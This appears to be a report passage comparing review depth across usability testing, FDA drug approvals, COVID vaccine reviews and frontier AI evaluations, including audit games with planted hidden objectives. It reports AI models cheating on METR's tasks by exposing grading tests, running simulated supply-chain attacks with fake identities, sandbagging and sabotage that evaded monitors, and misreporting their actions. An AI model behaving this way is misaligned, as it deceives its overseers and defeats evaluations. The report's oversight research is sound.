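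A few skilled reviewers can replace a larger number of weaker ones. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) found that usability specialists outperformed non-specialists, and that "double" specialists, who also knew the type of product, did better still. For a telephone banking system, the fitted λ was 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for specialists and 0.58 for double specialists. According to the formula, finding 80% of the problems would require seven non-specialists, four specialists or two double specialists.

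Even seven might be too optimistic for the non-specialists. Their fitted curve levels off at 12 problems, while the curves for both groups of specialists level off at 16. The model tends to underestimate totals, so the gap may not be exact, but the gap suggests that some problems were very hard to see without the right training.

### When reviewers share blind spots

The formula assumes that when one reviewer misses a problem, the next is no more likely to miss it. Suppose instead that all reviewers have the same training and cannot detect 10 of the 41 problems. Each reviewer has a 41% chance of finding each of the other 31, so one reviewer still finds 12.7 problems on average.

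| Reviewers | Problems found if misses are independent | Problems found if 10 are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 34.6 | 28.8 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 30.8 |
| 20 | 41.0 | 31.0 |

The two cases look almost the same for small teams, and the reviewers' own results would not reveal the difference. Nielsen and Landauer suggest estimating λ and N from the average numbers that one and two reviewers find:

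λ = 2 − found(2)/found(1) and N = found(1)/λ

With the numbers in the last column, this gives λ = 0.41 and N = 31. After ten reviewers, a manager using the estimate would conclude that almost nothing was left to find, even though 10 problems remained. In general, if a share b of faults is invisible to every reviewer, the chance of finding a particular fault can't exceed 1 − b, however large the team is.

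Extra reviewers also achieve less when some problems are merely harder to see than others. If half of the 41 problems have a 52% chance of discovery and the other half have a 10% chance, the average is still 31%, but ten reviewers find 34 problems instead of 40. Nielsen and Landauer recognised that problems differ in difficulty, but argued that a single curve could still describe them all because the rates of independent random processes add up. Adding the rates gives the total number of sightings, including repeats, but not the number of different problems found.

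Their curves nevertheless fitted the data well for up to 15 people. They noticed a small positive correlation between the problems that different people found, which they thought partly offset the errors from their other simplifications. The good fit is only limited evidence against blind spots, because a problem that nobody found could not appear in the data.

Later evidence from the Lucent experiment shows how hard the assumption is to check. Porter and colleagues tried to estimate the number of remaining faults from the overlap between reviewers' lists, as biologists estimate animal populations by recapturing tagged animals. They gave up partly because reviewers often found completely different faults. The low overlap suggests that each reviewer saw only a small part of what was there, but it can't show whether there were other faults that none of them could see.

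The success of reviewers with separate assignments suggests a partial remedy for shared blind spots. Ten people who look for different things, or who come from different fields, are less likely to miss the same problem than ten people with the same training and checklist. Parallel AI auditors may be especially likely to miss the same problems if they are all copies of one model.

### Staff numbers and drug approvals

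Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) compared staffing at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its approval times for 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies.

Much of the growth in staff followed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which let the FDA charge companies for reviews in return for meeting deadlines. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* reports that staff at the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,408 in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000. If every 100 extra staff shorten a review by 3.3 months, the 372 added should have shortened it by about 12 months.

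*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) shows that the average approval time fell by about 12 months, from 28.2 months in 1987–92 to 16.1 in 1997–2002. But it is hard to believe that staff explained the whole fall and that nothing else that changed in those years helped. The estimate also can't hold for much larger increases in staff, since it implies that another 490 people would have cut the average review time to zero.

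Other causes could account for part of the effect. Berndt and colleagues studied 662 approvals and found that approval times were already falling by 1.7% a year before the law. They estimated that without the law, the average would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. It actually fell to 14.2. By this estimate the law accounts for 6.2 of the 10 months saved, but it brought deadlines as well as staff. Wolfe (2014) argues that changes in rules and attitudes that came with the law also affected approvals.

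The mix of applications changed too, as patients' groups pressed for faster access to drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening illnesses. Larger companies also received faster approvals. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs and attributed this partly to the FDA's familiarity with those companies. Drugs under review at the same time share the same agency-wide staffing, so the 843 applications are much weaker evidence than 843 separate tests would be.

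The staffing result is still a plausible estimate of how much faster an agency can clear a queue, but it doesn't mean that assigning 100 more people to a single drug would save 3.3 months.

FDA records also distinguish the agency's own speed from the time taken by further rounds of review. The 1992 law set a target of completing 90% of standard reviews within 12 months, and the FDA generally met such targets. But a completed review can end in a letter listing deficiencies that the company then has to fix. In the law's first five years, only 14% of standard drugs won approval within 12 months, and a tenth of all approvals took longer than 42 months. More reviewers would not have shortened the time companies spent fixing deficiencies.

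### Faster approval and missed risks

If 100 extra staff shorten a review by 3.3 months, the agency may be doing the same checks sooner, or it may have dropped some. To tell which, researchers need to know what happened to patients after approval.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) looked at problems that emerged later. It first showed that deadlines affected when the FDA made decisions. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and it fell sharply after the deadline.

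They then compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, which alerts doctors to a serious risk, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. For example, if 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 12% of the deadline drugs would be.

One possible explanation is that staff rushed the final discussions about warnings and risk management. Another is that difficult drugs took until the deadline and would have caused more problems anyway. The researchers controlled for the type of disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, but this may not account for everything that made a drug hard to judge. FDA officials disputed a related paper from 2008.

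The result suggests that an agency can meet a time limit by reviewing drugs less deeply, and that this would not show in the average approval time. It isn't a general case against short reviews, because the comparison group included drugs approved well before the deadline.

### The COVID-19 vaccine reviews

In late 2020 and early 2021 the FDA reviewed three COVID-19 vaccines in about three weeks each.

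| Vaccine | Request to the FDA | Emergency authorisation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | November 20, 2020 | December 11, 2020 | 21 |
| Moderna | November 30, 2020 | December 18, 2020 | 18 |
| Johnson & Johnson | February 4, 2021 | February 27, 2021 | 23 |

These reviews are a rough natural experiment, because the pandemic changed the conditions of review suddenly and for reasons unrelated to any one vaccine. But it changed many conditions at once. FDA staff gave the vaccines priority and worked through the Thanksgiving holiday. When the agency later considered a full licence for the Pfizer vaccine, the head of its vaccine centre said it had brought in staff from elsewhere and put other work aside. The emergency authorisations also required less evidence than a full licence. We can't tell from the dates alone how much of the time saved came from extra people.

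The regulators had also started reviewing data before the companies applied for approval. The European Medicines Agency began examining data on the Pfizer vaccine on October 6, 2020, received the application at the end of November and recommended approval on December 21. The review took eleven weeks from the first data, or three weeks from the application. In the United States, the FDA had published in advance what the trials needed to show, so the companies and the reviewers had fewer questions to settle at the end.

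Adding reviewers could not shorten the follow-up of trial participants. The FDA wanted at least half of them to have been followed for two months after their last dose. Pfizer's two vaccine doses were 21 days apart, so the FDA had to wait about 81 days after the typical volunteer's first injection. The trial also needed enough participants to catch COVID-19. Recruiting more people or running the trial where infections were common could produce cases sooner, but neither would shorten the wait to learn what happened after six months.

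Pfizer's main safety data covered 18,801 vaccinated people. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 100,000, the chance of seeing even one case in a group that size is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁸⁸⁰¹ ≈ 17%

Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines was a risk of this kind. In mid-2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated about 41 reported cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29. If 3,000 of the vaccinated volunteers had been men under 30, the trial would have had about an 11% chance of producing one case, and nobody could have told whether the vaccine had caused it. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, six months after vaccinations began.

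Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a rare and dangerous combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. US authorities paused its use on April 13, 2021, after finding six cases among more than 6.8 million doses, and more cases were found later. The company had already paused its trial in October 2020, after a volunteer developed a clot in the brain. The volunteer turned out to have received the vaccine, but reviewers who knew about the case might not have been able to tell whether the vaccine had caused the clot.

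A longer review of the same trials would probably have missed both problems, because they usually appeared within weeks of vaccination. Reviewers needed data on millions of vaccinated people to detect them. Measuring how long protection lasted, however, required more time. In Pfizer's trial, efficacy against illness fell from 96% in the first two months after full vaccination to 84% after four months, a decline that more volunteers could not have revealed in December 2020.

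### Applying these results to new, high-hazard technology

The Lucent experiment is the only one of these comparisons that assigned reviewers at random, but it is the least like a review of a reactor or an advanced AI model. Its reviewers checked a few hundred lines of code at a time for colleagues who wanted the faults found. Its finding about waiting probably applies widely, since any review that relies on people with other work will have to wait for them. There is less reason to expect two reviewers to be enough for a system whose worst faults arise from interactions between parts.

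For a new technology, the fault-finding curve is most useful as a warning. Reviewers of a familiar product can estimate λ from earlier cases and later learn what they missed. Reviewers of a new technology lack that record, and the few experts may have learned from one another or from the developer. A regulator could test for blind spots by planting known faults, but the test would cover only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

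The drug-staffing estimate applies best to an agency with a long queue and established review methods. The FDA had evaluated hundreds of medicines before it hired more people, and new staff could learn from experienced colleagues. An AI testing centre that receives one model at a time may have no queue, and its staff may still be working out what to test.

The vaccine reviews were urgent and high-stakes, but they had advantages that other technologies may lack. Any harm from a vaccine occurs one person at a time, so doctors could detect a problem from a handful of cases and stop giving the doses. The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX, but only after two crashes. Operators can shut down a reactor after an accident, but the accident will already have released radiation. A developer can't recall every copy of an AI model it has published for anyone to download. For technologies like these, a regulator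 that approves quickly and relies on later monitoring assumes that the first failures will be small enough to learn from.

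## Frontier AI reviews: how long they lasted and what went into them

AI reviewers usually report what they could see and what they found, but seldom how much work they did. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, so the hours spent on its NuScale review could be estimated. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, assesses models for several developers. Companies give it free use of their models, but according to METR's *Featured Research* it takes no payment for this work, so there are no bills from which to estimate its hours.

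### What the public record contains

Even a detailed account of a review can omit how much time and staff it took. METR's June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) listed the kinds of access METR received but gave no testing dates, staff numbers or hours. METR (2026) had also examined Anthropic's evidence about its model Claude Opus 4.6 that spring. METR's later study of research at Anthropic is better documented. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes it as 11 weeks of work by a small team, which interviewed about 15 employees.

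Headcounts are public for two newer arrangements, in which outsiders work inside a company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has six people at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will be at OpenAI for four months.

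The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI later published further results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

In the table, a dash marks a missing entry. Longer technical documents may fill some of the gaps.

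| Reviewer and subject | Duration | People | Access | Could findings affect the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6, published May 2026 | – | – | Anthropic's risk report and some non-public material | No, the model was already out |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, published June 2026 | – | – | Two versions of the model, its full reasoning, OpenAI's answers to questions | METR had no formal oversight role |
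| AISI, GPT-6 Astra, before September 2026 | – | – | The model without its usual safeguards | Yes, if OpenAI chose to act on them |
| METR, pace of research at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | 11 weeks | Small team | Internal data and staff, but not unrestricted use of unreleased models | Not a release review |
| METR, inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | – | 6 | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | – |
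| Apollo Research, inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 4 months planned | 6 | Unreleased models, training data, monitoring records | – |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, published December 2026 | – | – | The models without their cyber safeguards | Not for GPT-6 Astra, which was already out |

No row has a total for staff-hours, test runs or computing power. The table can't be complete, because the American framework for government testing doesn't require anyone to disclose that a review took place.

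Publication dates don't show how long a review took or how much work went into it. METR published four pieces of work with developers between March 12 and May 19, 2026, so its staff were presumably working on several at once. One of them, a report on risks in February and March, came out at least seven weeks after the period it covered.

The headcounts allow a rough comparison with the older industries. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 4,000 hours at OpenAI. The NRC spent about 45 times as many staff-hours on the average reactor certification. METR's six people would spend about 12,000 hours a year at Anthropic if they also worked full time. The FAA averaged 11 full-time people on the 737 MAX, not counting Boeing's authorised staff, so METR's team is a little over half that size.

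### Three results from one set of tests

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why more testing doesn't always make a result more certain. METR tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate this, METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its success rate.

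GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count those attempts.

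| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases. METR didn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. Rerunning the tasks would not settle which rule is right, because the disagreement is about what cheating shows about ability. A model that breaks into the marking system has demonstrated a skill, but not the one the task was meant to measure.

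The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks. It didn't have many to begin with. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more at 31, up from 14 before January 2026. Even a model that never cheats leaves a wide margin of error on so few tasks. Suppose that it always solves some of the 31, always fails the others, and solves half overall. If the tasks are a random sample of all such work, the 95% margin is

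1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 31) ≈ 18 percentage points

This margin depends on the number of different tasks, so repeating each one a hundred times wouldn't narrow it. New tasks take time to prepare. A person would need at least 248 hours to do each of the existing 31 once, and someone also has to write the tasks and check that they work. Evaluators can prepare tasks before a model arrives and split the work among many people, but an evaluator who starts only when the review starts will probably finish too late.

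METR still judged the risk, concluding that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on results METR had not produced itself.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, since this suggested that it would notice worse behaviour too. This argument becomes weaker if later models are seen misbehaving less often, because they might be safer or might be better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that a traditional test before release can't show which is true, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A longer test with the same access couldn't show it either.

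OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. METR said that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### GPT-6 Astra before and after its release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on September 3, reports some outside evaluations under separate headings. AISI tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend, and how well people can monitor its reasoning. Apollo Research also tested alignment. These evaluations take up about three of the first 70 pages, and OpenAI did most of the testing described in those pages. However, page counts don't measure effort, and AISI also publishes its own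 results.

In one set of simulations, AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, never did so in a smaller set of tests. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers (also reported by Constantin, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It sometimes attacked simulated targets that AISI had told it were off limits.

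AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the rate doesn't describe what an ordinary user would see. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Tests of this kind fit easily into a short review. With 50 runs per model, rates like AISI's would produce about 15 attacks by Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be likely by chance. If each run took a day and the testers had enough computing power, all 100 could finish in a day. Rarer behaviour needs more runs but not necessarily more time. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 runs is

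1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

People would still have to read the suspicious runs and decide what had happened. The calculation also assumes that the scenario gives the model a reason to misbehave and that the model doesn't act differently when it suspects a test.

OpenAI's own tests raise doubts about that assumption. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on an evaluation without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. If a model consistently hid its abilities during testing, extra runs would only repeat the misleading result, though OpenAI's findings don't show that Astra did this in AISI's tests.

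Some tests had also become too easy to measure Astra's limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment of the model's hacking ability, Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The third category, evading detection, was still informative, since Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets.

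On December 1, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a new simulated company network. Its designers had reviewed the network's security and had not planted any way in. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into the network, which AISI called its hardest such test to date. If a model had failed, the testers couldn't have known whether it was too weak or the network had no usable flaw. The results came out three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If the network wasn't ready before that release, adding testers in August would not have produced this evidence in time.

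### When the developer's own tests decide

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after these outside reviews but dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Eastern Eye, the company's internal tests found that the later model didn't reliably stay within its instructions or tell users accurately what it had done. A developer's own testing can therefore affect whether a model is released, but counting it as outside review would be a mistake, like counting Boeing's test flights as FAA hours.

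GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes acts on bad test results, but it doesn't show how many faults the tests miss. The company had commercial reasons to release the model as well as safety reasons to hold it back.

Developers don't always describe their tests fully enough for outsiders to judge them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on recent models against a list of details that readers need to understand a test of chemical or biological knowledge. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included, at least in part, 11 of the 20 applicable details for one test and eight of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included at most five of 19 for any single test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included at most 11 of 23. Missing details make a test harder to check, but they don't mean that the test was poor.

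### Longer reviews at Anthropic

METR reviewed the evidence behind Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It found that the argument relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. An outsider with the right documents could find these weaknesses by reading closely.

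METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. New evidence also emerged during the ESBWR review, when other reactors revealed steam-dryer problems. But by the time the evidence about the model appeared, anyone the model might have harmed was already exposed to it. METR's findings changed the planned public version of Anthropic's report but not the release decision.

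The 11-week study that followed was broader and examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reviewed internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Even after 11 weeks and with a lot of internal data, the estimate ranged widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's staff disagreed about parts of the analysis.

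METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the full evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The public therefore has to trust METR, much as METR would have had to trust Anthropic if it had been given less access.

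As part of the same work, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, about 16 weeks after July 15. An early-warning threshold is less useful if outsiders learn only several months later that it may have been crossed.

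The delay also becomes a bigger problem as development speeds up. If Anthropic really was improving its models twice as fast, they improved as much during an 11-week review as they previously would have in 22 weeks. A longer review can give a more accurate answer, but one that is less relevant to the company's newest models.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), in which longer reviews go with greater confidence. Some of the access they describe is through an API, which lets users send requests to a model without seeing how it works inside. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave.

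| Level | Duration | Typical access | Typical methods | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training records, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | About $1 million or more |
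| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, and any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, short-notice inspections | Checking the hardware, several independent audit teams, unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year |

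The paper gives its costs as loose estimates. At the NRC's rate of $317 an hour, the price of an AAL-1 audit would buy about 950 to 1,900 hours, and $1 million would buy about 3,150. The actual number could be lower, because AI specialists may charge more and some of the money would pay for computing. Even the most expensive AAL-1 audit would cost about 1% as much as an average reactor certification billed at that rate.

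Each level is meant to find problems that the level below would miss. At AAL-1, auditors can discover that a model writes working attack code, or that a company's documents contradict its policies. They can't reliably discover that staff ignore a policy, or that the company has a second model they haven't been told about. At AAL-2, they can find careless work and cherry-picked test results in the areas they examine, but a company could still hide a training run. AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, and AAL-4 to catch even well-funded deception.

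Brundage and colleagues predict what auditors would find at different levels of audit. Their framework can't show that longer audits are deeper, because they don't report trials in which auditors at different levels looked for the same faults, and because duration, access, staffing and methods all increase together from one level to the next.

The kinds of mistake the paper describes help separate these factors. In *portfolio blindness*, for example, auditors examine a company's best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere. They could avoid this in a week if the company gave them a complete list of its models and a way to verify it, but another year with the same public model wouldn't help.

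Checking for *configuration drift* takes calendar time because a company may change a filter, connect the model to a new tool or send some users to another version after the audit. Reviewers have to come back to find these changes. Some of the time at AAL-3 is unavoidable for the same reason. Auditors can't watch a company decide whether to start a training run until the decision comes up, and adding more auditors wouldn't shorten the wait.

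Much of the work at AAL-2 lies between these cases. Auditors can repeat ten of the company's tests at the same time, and different people can interview different departments. Fifty people with full access might do in a few weeks what would take a small team months, though they would still need time to compare their findings and follow up on contradictions. Some of AAL-2's "months" therefore reflect small teams and slow access to documents, and the minimum duration may be considerably shorter.

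METR's study of research at Anthropic lasted as long as an AAL-2 audit and included the interviews such an audit calls for, but METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The study is therefore hard to assign to a level, and it shows why labeling an audit by its duration alone would be misleading.

### Late tests and automation

Critics object to the timing of outside tests as well as to how long reviewers get. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work. The problem arose much earlier in development. A company can also use a risky model internally for months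 before releasing it, and the danger may depend on how well the company monitors that use.

A longer final test would not answer this objection. Two more weeks just before release would give reviewers more time with the finished model, but could not prevent something that had already happened inside the company.

Developers point to automation as a way to do more within the time available. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it described its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which combined human red-teaming with large-scale automated testing. The claim is plausible for the number of tests, because a company can run thousands of automated tests at once. However, the period was not necessarily long, and the testing was OpenAI's own, so the claim is not evidence of how long outsiders had.

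Automation also helps with some parts of a review more than others. Software can run METR's 31 long tasks in parallel and flag suspicious answers, but METR still had to decide whether cheating counted as success. If automated tests share a fault, such as a marking system that models can break into, running more of them repeats the error. To show that automation had replaced review time without loss, a developer could compare the faults found by the old and new methods, since the number of tests alone can't show this.

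### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. At the White House later that month, several large developers agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. All these commitments are voluntary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed them but warned that the commitments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave little weight to their findings.

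Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an evaluator without those ties.

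On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR have company computers, office space and access to many internal systems. Anthropic wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what outside evaluators know. The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

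These terms were better than evaluators might have expected. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. But SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

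OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether they do so in tests or during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, in which the model learns from rewards. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access and sample versions of the model from different points in the run. This partly addresses the objection to late tests, because METR can study how a problem developed before the final version existed.

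Mowshowitz called the agreements good news but argued that they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each group the resources it needs for a particular assessment, rather than the general access an employee would have. This can limit the depth of a review, because an evaluator with access to a single training run may have to ask permission to follow an unexpected clue into another part of the company.

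Apollo's publishing terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Seeking confirmation also means waiting for OpenAI, and adding evaluators can't shorten that wait.

Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to outside assessment.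 Whoever is right about the dismissals, interviews will reveal less if staff think they could lose their jobs for being candid.

Evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the final review before release without making it shallower. They can learn how the systems work, prepare tests and examine early versions while the developer is still training the model, much as European regulators read vaccine data before they received a full application. The final review could then concentrate on what had changed. A fair comparison with a few weeks of outside testing would have to count the earlier months and hours too.

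## Experiments on auditing AI models with teams and with parallel agents

Nobody knows what share of GPT-6 Astra's faults its outside reviewers found, because nobody knows how many it had. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a fault into a model and asking auditors who know nothing about the fault to find it. The researchers can then count the hits, misses and false alarms. If auditors find the fault in 40 of 100 similar audits, the chance of detection is about 40%, which is one part of review depth.

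Researchers can also repeat the audit with more time, a different tool or fuller access, and see what changes. The FAA can't certify the 737 MAX a second time to learn what reviewers would have found with another 50,000 hours.

The results still depend on how closely a planted fault resembles a real one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) warn in *AuditBench* that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training, because planting one changes only a small part of the model's internal activity. Models can also have faults that nobody planted, which makes it harder to score an auditor who reports one.

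### Human teams

In an early game of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored it and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams discovered it. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 95%, and the result doesn't show how much access, skill or luck contributed.

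Later work on the same model suggests that access mattered. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that attempted the same task in 2025. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a tool for searching its training data were key to winning. Most outside evaluators have neither. Brundage and colleagues describe *black-box* access, in which evaluators see only a model's outputs, as typical of current third-party evaluations.

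*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) recorded auditors' hours as well as their access. In its main game, three or four auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged (hid an ability during a test), and had to identify those two.

For the first 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, the auditors could study the models' answers, try different prompts and measure internal activity. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration sharply raised the missed sandbagger's score, which showed that it had been underperforming.

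By training the model, the auditors found what they had missed in twice as many hours without training. This suggests that access matters more than time, but the comparison isn't clean, because the auditors got the extra hours and the extra access together, and the result concerns only one model. The team's overall record also stayed poor. It classified two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by judging all five to be hiding something. Training sometimes improved honest models too, so a rising score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

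One person did much better in two hours on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. An Anthropic researcher with experience of the company's real audits used the transcripts to classify all five models correctly.

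| Audit | Auditors' time | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, practice game with simpler models | 40 person-hours | Models' answers, prompting | Missed one of two sandbaggers |
| Sandbagging, main game, first phase | 160 person-hours | The same, plus internal activity | One of five models right |
| Sandbagging, main game, second phase | 80 more person-hours | The same, plus training | Two of five models right |
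| Overt sabotage | 2 hours | Transcripts and scores from an automated agent | Five of five models right |

How hard the faults were to find mattered far more than the hours spent. Reviewers of a new model don't know how well its faults are hidden, so they can't tell in advance whether 160 hours is more than enough or far too little. The hours also leave out preparation, because auditors in the sandbagging games could develop and test their methods before they received the models and the clock started.

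### Pooling many agents

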